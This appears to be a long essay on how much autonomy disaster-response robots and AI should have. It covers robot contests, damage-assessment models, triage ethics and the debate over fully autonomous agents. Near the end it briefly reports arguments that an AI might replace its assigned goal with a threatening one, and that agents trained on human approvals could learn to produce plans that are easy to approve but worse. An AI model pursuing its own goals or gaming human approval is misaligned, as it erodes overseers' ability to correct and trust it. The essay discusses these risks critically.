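After the attacks of September 2001, rescuers sent robots into gaps under the World Trade Center rubble that neither people nor dogs could enter. After the tsunami of March 2011, robots inspected the reactor buildings at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Kleiner's *Why The Future Of Disaster Relief Will Rely On Robots* describes the collapse of a parking garage in Manhattan in April 2023. Rescuers were reluctant to stay inside, so they used drones and a robot dog to look for survivors. The dog fell over in the rubble, but the mayor called the robots a success because they had made sure that rescuers hadn't overlooked anyone.

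Murphy says that the disaster robots she presents were all teleoperated, meaning that a person controlled them remotely. She adds that operators turn off autonomous functions when robots have them. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, give three reasons why remote control is still usual:

- A partly collapsed building is hard for software to navigate.
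- Some of the work requires human abilities, such as judging whether a victim is alive or talking to one.
- Industries in which an accident would be disastrous tend to be conservative and distrust autonomous systems.

Some of the robots at Fukushima had autonomous functions, but the responders distrusted them and used only remote control. Plant workers drove the robots after brief training, often for many hours in protective suits while their radiation alarms sounded. The response therefore can't show whether autonomy would have worked, but it does show that the alternative was poor, since it relied on novices under extreme stress.

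Murphy puts more of the blame on autonomy itself, which she says doesn't help if it is unreliable or unpredictable. She says the operators at Fukushima had a familiar robot but a new mission in new surroundings, and they were jet-lagged and worried when a second major earthquake struck. During Hurricane Harvey in Texas in 2017, the robots, missions and surroundings were familiar, but the operators were still tired, out of practice and under pressure over money. She concludes that an emergency is the worst time to try something new.

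She also says that for autonomy to be worth using, the operator should be able to tell what the robot is doing, and the robot should be reliable, indicate how likely it is to succeed, and do the whole task, not just the easy part. For example, if a building has three corridors that each take 3 minutes to drive and three doors that each take 10 minutes to open, software that handles only the corridors frees the operator for 9 of the 39 minutes. But if the operator then needs 2 minutes at each door to work out how the robot is standing, the mission takes 45 minutes, and the software is useful only if the operator has something better to do with the 9 minutes.

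A second person may help more than software. Murphy claims that two people are nine times as effective as one in such surroundings. Even if the true figure is much lower, an agency that compares an autonomous robot with a lone operator may be using the wrong baseline.

### An hour to put away one small object

Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022), in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, describe in detail what remote control demands. They took part as trainee operators in a five-day exercise run by KHG, an organisation that Germany's nuclear industry founded in 1977 to respond to accidents. None of KHG's robots had autonomous functions.

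The main robot, Telemax, had wheels, retractable flippers for climbing, a jointed arm and four cameras. A small camera robot on a cable followed it so that the operator could also see Telemax from outside. Each robot had its own operator. KHG's operators normally work from a truck with filtered air, parked at a safe distance.

The trainees warmed up by driving the Telemax robot out of a crowded warehouse and using its arm to stack six wooden pieces into a slide for a steel ball. In the main mission, they had to retrieve a pretend radioactive object the size of an AA battery from a closed room. The operator hooked the door handle with a wire loop on the robot's arm, then pulled the door open by reversing the robot while moving the arm. Telemax then had to climb a steep ramp in the doorway. Once the robot was inside, the operator found the object, took the lid off a shielded container, put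 the object in, replaced the lid, drove out and closed the door.

Three trainees attempted the mission, which took about 65 minutes on average. Two needed a team member to stand near the robot and guide them as they drove it out. In a real accident, radiation would have kept that helper away.

Chiou and colleagues identify two main causes of the difficulty. The cameras gave narrow views, and the light and picture quality varied, so the operator struggled to understand what was around the robot. The operator also had to control the wheels, flippers and many arm joints by hand. Doing both at once quickly tired the trainees, and they began to make unnecessary movements. Better cameras and three-dimensional maps would make the robot's surroundings easier to understand, but the operator would still have to control every joint.

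They therefore recommend variable autonomy. The robot could drive itself across a safe area while the operator studies the next room, and it could help the operator steer through a narrow passage or grasp an object with the arm. The operator could take full control for a delicate movement or after an unexpected failure. KHG's professional operators also said they wanted autonomy introduced gradually, with a person still involved.

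This recommendation is sensible, but the exercise didn't test it. Remote control overloaded these trainees, and without an autonomous robot for comparison, the exercise couldn't show how much autonomy would have helped. Only three trainees took part, and the researchers relied on notes and informal conversations for their observations.

Experiments published by Chiou and colleagues in 2021 provide more direct evidence. Operators who could switch between driving a robot and letting it navigate itself navigated better than those with only one mode. In a simulation, performance improved again when the software could switch modes too, and the operators' workload fell. With a real robot, however, the operator and the software came into conflict over control. For example, software that measures progress might take over from an operator who has stopped on purpose to look around. The experiments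 tested navigation, while some of the hardest work in the nuclear exercise involved the robot's arm.

*TRIFFID* (Cani, Koletsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned European system that would combine autonomy with remote control. A ground robot would accompany firefighters and do tasks such as mapping or delivering supplies. If debris blocked its way, an operator would send a drone to survey the area. If the robot still couldn't continue, or lost contact, it would return to base, rejoin the crew or ask for new orders. A human drone pilot would remain on standby. Cani and colleagues report no field results.

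### Robots that explored out of radio contact

Remote control stops working when rock blocks the signal. In 2017, DARPA began the Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which teams of robots had to map and search unfamiliar underground spaces.

In the 2021 final, DARPA hid 40 objects, including backpacks and mannequins, along a course. Teams had an hour and got one point for each object they identified correctly and located to within five metres. Two teams found 23 objects each. CERBERUS, led by Kostas Alexis of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, won on a tie-break, ahead of a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency.

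Kleiner cites Viktor Orekhov, a technical adviser to DARPA, as saying that the best teams gave their robots some autonomy. A robot that lost contact could explore alone for a limited time, then return to radio range and transmit its findings. Robots could also drop small radio relays along the way, or pass a message through another robot that was still in contact.

Autonomy also let one person supervise a team. CSIRO's robots divided the work among themselves, so if a rolling robot found a corridor too narrow to enter, a smaller walking robot could take over. A robot could also send information to another robot nearer the entrance, which would carry it back into radio range.

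In one run, a CSIRO robot would not enter a corridor that led to an unexplored area. The operator took control and drove it in, but the slope was so steep that the robot flipped over backwards and crushed the drone it was carrying. The robot's sensors had detected the slope, while the operator knew only that the area beyond was unexplored. In response, CSIRO had the operator mark the most important areas and let the robots choose how to reach them. This division makes sense because each decision goes to whichever of the two has better information. It would work badly if the operator knew something about the corridor that the robot's sensors couldn't detect, such as a gas leak.

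The contest is good evidence that robots can explore while out of contact, but it doesn't show that they can replace a search team. Even the best teams missed 17 of the 40 objects, and finding a mannequin earned no more points than finding a backpack. Many robots broke down or got stuck, and after an hour most teams had only one or two still working. People removed the broken robots after the contest, but in a real mine a stranded robot might block the only passage. DARPA also didn't run the same robots with and without autonomy, so the leading teams may have done better partly because of their hardware.

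Breakdowns affect how long a robot should explore before it reports. Suppose a robot has 50 minutes, and each trip beyond radio range includes 10 minutes of travel. It can explore for 40 minutes in one trip or for 15 minutes in each of two trips. If it breaks down before getting back, the operators learn nothing from that trip. With a 1% chance of a breakdown every minute, the operators receive an average of 24 minutes of exploration from the single trip and 21 from the two trips combined. With a 3% chance, they receive about 9 from the single trip and 10 from the two. A fragile robot should therefore report more often, even though it then spends more of its time travelling.

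### Putting out fires and assessing storm damage

The autonomous track of XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million competition, requires machines to act on what they find. The original rules gave each team ten minutes to find and suppress a dangerous fire somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres while leaving decoy fires alone. XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* lists a $3.5 million grand prize and a $1 million bonus for accurate detection. One team it describes, from Valley Christian High School, uses a sensor network to locate a fire and software to guide heavy drones to it.

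XPRIZE's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026) announced five finalists in January. The University of Sheffield, which contributed to one of the teams, says there were four in the finals, from a field of 130. According to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap*, the tests ran for two weeks in June 2026 near Nenana, in rural Alaska. The systems had to detect, locate and suppress fires without human intervention, and the tests measured their speed, accuracy, autonomy and success at suppression.

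No winner or scores appear to have been published, so we can't yet tell from the finals how well these systems work. A fire service would need to know how many fires they put out, how often they responded to harmless ones, and how they behaved near crewed aircraft. Suppose a region has 200 heat sources each day, of which two are wildfires and the rest are things like bonfires and factory chimneys. A system that recognises 95% of wildfires but mistakes 5% of the other sources for wildfires would send out drones about 12 times a day, 10 of them needlessly. That might be acceptable, because dropping water on a bonfire does little harm. A drone that hit a firefighting helicopter would do far more harm, so the service could keep drones out of any area where crews were already flying.

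Software has done more in the field when used only to interpret pictures. In 2024, responders to Hurricanes Debby and Helene used a model from Texas A&M University to assess damage in drone pictures, and it covered 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. This speed is useful because drone teams may collect more pictures after a hurricane than people can examine. But the assessment helps only if it is accurate, and responders must still decide which building a rescue team should visit.

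### Five decisions about old pictures

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* makes the bolder claim that software outperformed people with disaster experience at a series of disaster decisions. In the study, D'cruz and colleagues divided a disaster into five levels, each with one decision. A scenario passed through all five levels unless a wrong answer ended it early.

The table shows the F1 score of a separate model for each level. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Each figure is the average score across all categories at that level, weighted equally.

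| Level | Decision | Data | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the post informative about the disaster? | Twitter posts with pictures | 0.82 |
| 2 | Does it concern affected people, damaged infrastructure, relief efforts or something else? | Twitter posts with pictures | 0.74 |
| 3 | Is the damage severe, or is there little or none? | Twitter posts with pictures | 0.73 |
| 4 | Is there major damage or none? | Satellite pictures | 0.998 |
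| 5 | Is a building destroyed or not? | Drone pictures | 0.65 |

The posts came from CrisisMMD, a collection of 16,058 tweets and 18,082 pictures from seven disasters in 2017. The satellite pictures came from xBD, which has 22,068 pairs of pictures from 19 disasters. The drone pictures came from RescueNet, which has 4,494 pictures taken after Hurricane Michael.

Each model produced a confidence score for every possible answer. A second program received these scores and either chose an answer or requested more data. It learned by trial and error, gaining 1 point for a correct answer, losing 5 for a wrong one, and losing 1 for each request. D'cruz and colleagues compared it with a benchmark that always chose the answer with the highest score.

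They also recruited 61 people through social media and personal contacts: 12 who worked in rescue or relief operations, 30 volunteers and 19 disaster victims. Fifty-two of the 61 were Indian. Together, the participants completed 421 scenarios on a website, where they saw the posts and pictures but not the models' confidence scores.

The program was right 88% of the time and the people 63.34%. The claimed 38.93% improvement in accuracy is relative to the people's score, and the absolute difference is about 25 percentage points. The benchmark was right 82% of the time, so about 19 of those points came from the models that read the posts and pictures, and the other 6 came from the program that chose among their answers.

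The claim of 60.94% greater stability is weaker. It refers to a fall in the standard deviation of accuracy, a measure of how much results vary, from 0.3841 for the benchmark to 0.15 for the program. If a system is right with probability p and each answer counts as 1 or 0, the standard deviation of single answers is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

For the benchmark's accuracy of 82%, this gives 0.384, exactly the figure the study reports. For the program's accuracy of 88%, it gives 0.325, more than twice the reported 0.15. But if each of the program's results is an average of five independent answers, the figure falls to about 0.145. The study may therefore have compared single answers from the benchmark with averages from the program. If both were measured in the same way, the improvement in stability would be about 15%.

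Other figures in the study are also inconsistent. Scenario scores are supposed to run from −5 to 5, so their standard deviation can't exceed 5, but the study reports 11.5 for the benchmark. It also reports that the program scored 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios and averaged 1.4. Even if it had scored −5 in all the others, its average would have been 4.6.

### Why the people scored so low

The comparison with people is also less fair than it appears, because the test probably didn't measure the skills that professionals use in a disaster. Despite their professional experience, the rescue and relief workers were right 65.2% of the time, almost the same as the victims (65.8%), while the volunteers scored 61.3%.

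The study partly measured how well participants could guess the labels. To simplify the task, D'cruz and colleagues merged several categories, but differently at different levels. A building with minor damage counted as having "major damage" in a satellite picture but "no damage" in a drone picture. A model can learn such conventions from thousands of examples, while the participants had only a tutorial. Crowdworkers labelled the Twitter posts and made some errors, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

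The simulation used to train the program also handled requests for more data unrealistically. It replaced the case with a different one chosen at random, whereas a coordinator who asks for another picture of a damaged school expects to see the same school. The participants requested more data in about 10% of cases and the program never did. The study treats this as a sign of efficiency, but a system that never requests more data could be dangerous in a real disaster.

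The study attributes lower scores among its busiest participants to disaster fatigue. That explanation is based on one person from each group, and the volunteer who completed the most scenarios scored slightly above the volunteers' average.

### From a correct label to a good decision

Even a perfectly fair test of this kind would be weak evidence for letting software make live decisions, because labelling damage is only part of deciding what to do. A coordinator who knows that a house is destroyed still has to choose between searching it and searching a school with no reported damage. The right choice depends on how many people are likely to be inside, how long they can survive, and which roads are open, none of which the test included.

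Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 messages, of which 20 are from trapped people. If it files those 20 under general information and sorts the rest correctly, it is 98% accurate but has missed everyone who needs rescuing. A system that finds all 20 but wrongly flags 100 others as urgent is 90% accurate, yet most rescue services would prefer it.

The archive may also be too similar to the training data. D'cruz and colleagues trained and tested their models on posts from the same seven disasters, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would perform in a new disaster. Testers could learn more by training on six of the disasters and testing on the seventh.

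A live system also affects what information it receives later. People in the worst-hit district may have no phone signal, while those in a lightly damaged one post hundreds of pictures. If the software sends teams to the second district, they will report more damage there, and the software may then send even more. Testing on an archive can't reveal this problem because its data stay the same wherever the software sends teams.

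An emergency service could learn more by recording the software's proposals during a real disaster without acting on them, as a team can with a piloted drone. But this wouldn't show what would have happened if teams had followed them.

### What damage-assessment models miss

Software assesses damage quickly, but its accuracy depends greatly on how difficult the question is. D'cruz and colleagues cite a model that identified the main cause of damage in satellite pictures of six kinds of disaster with 99.59% accuracy, though responders usually know already whether they are dealing with a flood or a fire. A model that assessed flood damage in aerial pictures of Texas was 85.6% accurate.

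Grading individual buildings is harder. The xBD satellite collection uses four grades of damage, from none to destroyed. The original model for it had an average F1 of 0.59, and later ones have exceeded 0.71. The 0.998 in the study of disaster decisions came from an easier task with two categories. An agency deciding which damaged houses are safe to enter needs the finer grades, so the lower scores are a better guide to what it can expect.

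The models often do worst on the cases that matter most to rescuers. In the study's test data, for every 100 Twitter posts about affected people, the model for Twitter posts found 51 and wrongly included about 58 others. For every 100 cases with destroyed buildings, the model for drone pictures found 47 and raised about 19 false alarms.

Part of the reason is that only 686 of the 9,275 posts at level 2 concerned affected people, so the model had few examples to learn from. Posts about missing people are so rare that most researchers merge them with a broader category. D'cruz and colleagues combined them with posts about injured or dead people, so a coordinator can't learn from their model that someone is missing, however accurate it becomes. A standard model for the RescueNet drone pictures did well overall, and the areas it marked overlapped the correct ones by 81% on average. But it did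 far worse on blocked roads, which an ambulance driver needs to know about.

A high overall accuracy can hide these failures. In xBD, undamaged buildings outnumber the next largest category eight to one. Suppose a town has 800 undamaged buildings, 100 with minor damage, 60 with major damage and 40 that are destroyed. A model that labels every building undamaged is 80% accurate but misses all 200 damaged buildings. Buyers should ask for the recall and precision of each category, especially the rare ones.

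Models may also do worse in places unlike those in their training pictures. Most of xBD's pictures show the United States and the western Pacific, and D'cruz and colleagues note that models trained on them rarely transfer well to regions with little data. These models also transfer poorly to radar pictures, which matters after a storm because radar works through cloud. Before relying on a model, an agency elsewhere could check it against a few hundred local buildings that its own engineers have inspected.

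How much these errors matter depends on how the agency uses the results. If rescue teams visit only the buildings that the drone model marks as destroyed, they will miss 53 of every 100 destroyed buildings. If they use the model only to choose which buildings to visit first, and check the rest later, the people in those 53 wait longer but still get a visit. The agency can therefore use such a model to set the order of visits long before it would be safe to use it to rule buildings out.

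### Warning, dispatch, triage and evacuation

Automatic warnings have the strongest record in the field. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026), a review of 198 studies that was still a preprint in January 2026, describes how Japan's earthquake system processes readings automatically and issues alerts within seconds. In the United States, AI models forecast hurricanes, but people decide when to alert communities. This difference fits the argument from emergency, since a hurricane usually gives officials time to decide and an earthquake doesn't.

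SAPEA reports that AI weather models have outperformed the best conventional ones on forecasts up to ten days ahead, including forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks. The AI models can produce overconfident forecasts when the climate or landscape has changed since the period their data cover. SAPEA therefore suggests combining them with conventional models, which often perform better on events unlike past ones.

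An accurate warning is useful only if people act on it. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* reports a simulation in which only 42% of participants took the recommended action within 20 minutes of a generic flood message. In a study of 52 people, those given personalised advice by an AI system reported less mental effort than those given generic alerts. This evidence is encouraging but thin, and it comes from the system's own developer. It supports using AI to draft advice more than letting it send advice without review.

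For dispatch, Liu and colleagues cite research in which drones delivered defibrillators 2 to 8 minutes faster than ground transport. The drones save time by flying over traffic, so a human dispatcher could take a few seconds to approve each flight and still keep most of the time saved. Evidence for software that chooses where to send people is weaker. A trial in one municipality, also reported by the developer of the AI warning system, found 26% fewer duplicate assignments when the software coordinated volunteers.

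Triage means deciding whom to help first. Its accuracy is especially hard to measure because there may be no correct answer to compare it with. SAPEA describes two methods that used the same data to rank the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. Many communes that one method ranked among the most vulnerable were among the least vulnerable in the other's ranking. If an agency had used these rankings to distribute food, its choice of method could have determined which communes received any, and no later measurement could have shown which ranking was right. Better accuracy also wouldn't settle whether software should be allowed to choose between patients, because that is partly an ethical question.

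Ordering evacuations is the task with the least evidence for autonomy, and software that gave such orders would have almost no record to support it. Officials order few evacuations, and nobody can observe what would have happened if people had stayed. SAPEA notes that crisis decisions depend on local knowledge, institutions and politics that AI may not be able to take into account. Liu and colleagues find that people generally oversee critical decisions even in highly automated systems, and that few systems in real use learn as they operate.

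The table rates the evidence for letting a system carry out each task without a person's approval.

| Task | What systems have done | Where | Evidence for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Explored and mapped tunnels out of radio contact; assessed damage in pictures | Contests and archives, with some field use | Good for exploration; mixed for grading damage |
| Search | Found 23 of 40 hidden objects in an hour | A contest; people still steer most robots in real searches | Moderate where there is no radio link |
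| Warning | Issued earthquake alerts within seconds | The field | Strong for earthquakes; limited for personalised advice |
| Dispatch | Delivered defibrillators faster; reduced duplicate assignments | Studies of drone delivery and one municipal trial | Limited, since most of the benefit may not need autonomy |
| Triage | Sorted posts and pictures, but missed about half of the posts about affected people | Archives | Weak |
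| Evacuation orders | Produced forecasts for the officials who decide | The field, for forecasts only | Almost none |

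## Should some decisions stay with people whatever the benefit?

The evidence for letting software do triage is weak, but it could improve. Suppose an earthquake fills a field hospital with badly injured people, and a program decides who goes into surgery first without a medic's approval. Suppose also that in trials, 3 in every 1,000 patients died because the program ranked them wrongly, compared with 5 when tired medics did the ranking. Some people would say the hospital should use the program, but others would refuse even if the difference were larger, because they think comparing benefit with risk is the wrong test for this decision.

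In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin compared robots with human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear or anger. He thought that robots without these emotions might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that the lives this saved would be a moral reason to use them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that an army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The army must meet this condition before it weighs the weapon's benefits against its harms. Similarly, a good result doesn't justify a surgeon operating on a patient who has refused.

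### When nobody is fairly to blame

Sparrow built on a problem Andreas Matthias had described in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can explain in a manual how it will behave, and an operator who follows the manual has control. But if a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour depends partly on what it encounters, so the manufacturer can't predict it and the operator can't fully control it. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, and that traditional ideas of responsibility couldn't close the gap.

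Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets. The officer who launched it didn't choose the target, and blaming the officer becomes less fair the more the aircraft decides for itself. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using the aircraft is wrong because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

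The same could happen in the field hospital. Suppose the program ranks a woman with internal bleeding too low because her blood pressure is still normal, and she dies. The developer had tested the program on thousands of cases, the hospital's director had bought it after a good trial, and the medic on duty had followed the procedure. If all of them took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame. But there is no such gap when someone failed to take care. Boeing, for example, left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and existing ideas of responsibility are enough to blame the company for that.

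One reply is to assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a high-ranking commander could freely accept responsibility for whatever the machine does. It would then be less unfair to blame the commander, who could have declined. In the hospital, the director could accept responsibility before the program ranks its first patient.

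The organisation may make someone with too little power responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The medic on duty could easily become one. Responsibility should therefore go to somebody who could have demanded more tests or refused to use the program.

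A second reply is that people can share responsibility, as they already do when a large organisation causes harm through many small decisions. The developer would answer for the tests, the director for choosing the program and the medic for ignoring an obvious mistake. When a machine learns, more people may be responsible. Carlsen and colleagues, writing about rescue robots, suggest that a robot's previous owners might also be responsible for what it does. Sharing responsibility works best if each person answers for something they had a duty to do, because otherwise each can blame the others.

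The hospital could also take responsibility simply because it chose to use the program. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for injuries even if the keeper was careful. A similar rule would compensate the woman's family and give the hospital a financial reason to improve the program. However, in their 2017 work on rescue robots, Harbers and colleagues distinguish legal accountability from moral blame. Compensation can settle legal accountability without showing that anyone deserves blame.

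Whether the remaining gap matters depends partly on what it would take to avoid it. Suppose two of the five deaths under the medics' ranking result from carelessness. Keeping the medics would then mean two more deaths per 1,000 patients, and in return their families would have someone to blame. Most patients would probably prefer the better chance of survival. Sparrow's argument is more persuasive for weapons because he bases it on the respect that armies owe the people they try to kill, whereas a hospital tries to save everyone it ranks.

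Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply to Sparrow that the main question is whether a machine distributes risk fairly. They argue that some autonomous weapons could meet that standard and that the public has a responsibility to regulate how companies design and make them. If they are right, whether the program exposed the woman to more than her fair share of the risk matters more than whether her family can blame somebody.

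### Control without approval

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for keeping decisions under human control without requiring a person to approve each one. People who want such control often assume that this approval is necessary.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A landmine fails this condition because it explodes the same way under a soldier and a child. The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible.

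A rescue robot that has lost its radio link could meet both conditions without anyone approving each turn it makes. Suppose the fire chief wants it to find survivors without making their situation worse. The robot slows down where the rubble is unstable, backs away from a beam that a survivor is leaning on, and returns when its air sensor detects gas. Its behaviour tracks the chief's reasons. If the chief has watched it in drills, knows that it sometimes mistakes dust for a solid wall, and decided how far it could go, its behaviour also traces back to someone who understands the robot.

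Approval doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. If a medic confirms every ranking but doesn't know what information the program uses, the medic's signature isn't enough to meet the tracing condition. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado also had the power to refuse, but the system failed to track the most important fact, that the aircraft was friendly, and classified it as a missile.

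Tracing doesn't solve Matthias's problem. If the fire chief had to foresee every movement, no learning robot would qualify. A more reasonable requirement is that the chief understands what kinds of mistakes the robot makes, roughly how often it makes them, and when they become more likely. People already take responsibility for rescue dogs on roughly this basis. The requirement is harder to meet for an agent with access to the whole internet, because perhaps nobody can list even the kinds of harm it could do.

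### Does a machine's ranking wrong the patient?

A patient might accept that the program is accurate and still object to a machine ranking their claim to surgery. The objection can't just be that the program follows rules, because emergency crews do too. Under START, a widely used American triage method, a casualty who can walk has to wait, while one breathing more than 30 times a minute goes near the front.

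A medic who applies the START triage rule understands what it would mean for the patient to die, and can depart from the rule when it plainly doesn't fit. A machine that reads only pulse and breathing can't detect that a man is breathing fast because he has just carried his daughter in. A medic's discretion is valuable, but it can let the medic favour a friend or someone who complains loudly. A trial could count how often departures from the rule help patients and how often they harm them.

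The patient may also want an explanation and a chance to correct a mistake. The program could explain that it ranked them fourth because they had a normal pulse and a closed fracture, but someone would still have to listen if the patient replied that they take a drug that slows their pulse. Giving patients no way to challenge a mistake seems more clearly wrong than having a machine rank them.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Diebel and colleagues in which people saw decisions made entirely by AI as procedurally less fair than decisions that involved a human, and therefore trusted the official responsible less. This reaction can't prove that the procedure is unfair, since people may also distrust procedures that treat them well. But it matters in a disaster if patients who distrust an AI's ranking refuse to wait their turn.

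Requiring a person to make the final decision may also leave more of the triage to the machine than it appears to. Amigoni and Schiaffonati (2018) note that a robot may decide the order in which it reports victims to rescuers. Suppose it finds 12 victims and reports one every five minutes, and rescuers set out as soon as they hear of each one. The twelfth victim waits 55 minutes longer than the first, even though the rescuers made every decision to go.

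### Who bears the errors?

Fairness is also the most common concern in the small body of research on the ethics of rescue robots. A search of five databases returned 429 results, but only six papers met the reviewers' criteria. Four discussed fairness or discrimination. The other concerns were excessive expectations, the replacement of workers, privacy, responsibility, safety and trust. Only one paper examined real deployments. The search covered only papers about "rescue robots" or "disaster robots", so it would have missed most work on triage software. These counts reflect what researchers worry about and don't measure how often such harms occur.

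Brandão and colleagues (2020) imagine a drone that starts its search from a base in a city centre full of students. It finds many people quickly, but most are young and likely to survive anyway, while older people elsewhere wait.

Counting lives saved instead of people found can remove some of this unfairness. Suppose the drone finds 30 people an hour in the centre, of whom 2% would die without help, and 12 an hour in the outskirts, of whom 15% would. If everyone it finds gets help in time, an hour in the centre saves 0.6 lives and an hour in the outskirts saves 1.8. A team that counts only people found will send the drone to the centre, even though sending it to the outskirts is fairer and saves more lives.

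But suppose the outskirts are so spread out that the drone finds only 3 people an hour there. An hour there then saves 0.45 lives, and a drone that maximises lives saved will never leave the centre. Sending it to the outskirts a quarter of the time would lose about 0.9 lives over 24 hours. Someone who thinks that everyone is owed some chance of rescue may accept that loss. Brandão and colleagues also note that planning fair routes requires personal data about where different groups live, and that the drone's path could reveal some of that data.

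Biased training data can shift harm onto one group even when the total falls. Suppose 100 urgent patients come from each of two districts, and medics miss 22 from each. A program misses 10 from the first district and 30 from the second because it learned mostly from the first district's hospital records. Replacing the medics' judgement with the program's would reduce the total missed from 44 to 40, but increase the number missed in the second district from 22 to 30.

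| Who ranks the patients | Missed, first district | Missed, second district | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medics | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Program | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Program for the first district, medics for the second | 10 | 22 | 32 |

The program misses four fewer patients overall, but eight more from the second district, which had no part in choosing the data. Both districts do best if the hospital uses the program only for the district where it outperforms the medics. The medics may also improve, because they would have half as many patients to rank. The hospital can discover this only if it measures errors separately for each district. Staff would also have to explain why patients in neighbouring beds go through different procedures, which could look like discrimination.

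A consistent program may be fairer than exhausted staff. If a medic ranks an injury differently after 20 hours on duty, two patients with equal claims get different treatment because of when they arrived. A program with fixed rules would rank them alike, and the hospital could publish those rules before a disaster. But not all software is this consistent. Changing a few names changed GPT-4's judgement of some pieces of code, and a program that reacted similarly to the wording of a medical note would be no fairer than a tired medic.

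A consistent program also repeats its mistakes. Tired medics' errors are spread across many patients, while a program that misreads one symptom may harm everyone who has it. A repeated error is easier to find and correct, so consistency is fairer in the long run if someone is looking for such errors. Otherwise, the same group of patients may get worse care in every disaster.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

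Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and her co-authors make a more general case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They examine how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and truthfulness, change as an agent gains autonomy. Safety risks increase because steps that look harmless individually can combine to do harm. An agent that can use a bank account to make purchases can also empty it. Efficiency may improve, but only if the agent is accurate enough that correcting its mistakes doesn't use up the time it saves.

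Mitchell and her co-authors conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and they support agents with some autonomy under human control. Their argument against full autonomy compares benefit with risk, so a clear benefit would be a reason to repeat the comparison. The argument includes no probabilities or sizes of harm, so it can show that a risk grows but not that the risk outweighs a particular benefit. However, they also say that people should always keep some control, even over an AI with general abilities like a person's. That claim would require an argument that doesn't depend on which benefits exist today.

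Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) take a firmer position in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. Their first argument is that an AI system might replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. They refuse to set a date after which full autonomy might become acceptable, because they think some of their arguments will always apply. Other arguments, such as the one about biased training data, concern faults that better systems might not have, so those arguments would need checking again as systems change.

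The two papers define full autonomy differently. Mitchell and her co-authors call an agent fully autonomous if it can create and run new code, so Claude Code would qualify even when its user approves every action. Adewumi and colleagues mean a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, which few people would defend. The triage program has one task and a fixed objective, and it doesn't create and run new code, so a ban on fully autonomous AI under either definition would still let it rank patients without approval.

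Some replies defend full autonomy. Mitchell and her co-authors cite claims that it could help researchers understand intelligence and correct for human irrationality, and that an AI with general abilities would necessarily be autonomous. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from ability, which is a reason to reject the last claim. Adewumi and colleagues discuss Riesen's 2022 argument for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but object that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws the weapons should obey or how anyone could confirm their reliability. Better tests could weaken the second objection but not the first.

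Other writers dispute how much people can usefully control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends human involvement where a wrong decision could do serious harm, but warns that decisions often happen too fast for this and that people's biases can make a system's errors worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that people can't approve every action in a long, complex task. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve everything, but Mitchell and her co-authors don't call for that.

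They support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. As with Patriot, real attacks were so rare that even a very small error rate would have been unacceptable. But people caught the error because they had a few minutes and independent information, so the incident is much weaker support for human control where people have neither.

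Mitchell's later work makes human control look like a less dependable safeguard. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to people who supervise AI agents. They add that developers may train agents on people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could teach agents to produce plans that are easy to approve, even if the plans are worse. They describe this feedback loop as a possibility and did not measure it.

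Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people won't need to supervise AI once it reliably does what they want. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that some failures are unavoidable because users want conflicting things. The second point applies well to triage, where two patients who need the same operating table can't both get what they want, however reliable the program becomes.

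### What Ghanem leaves to people

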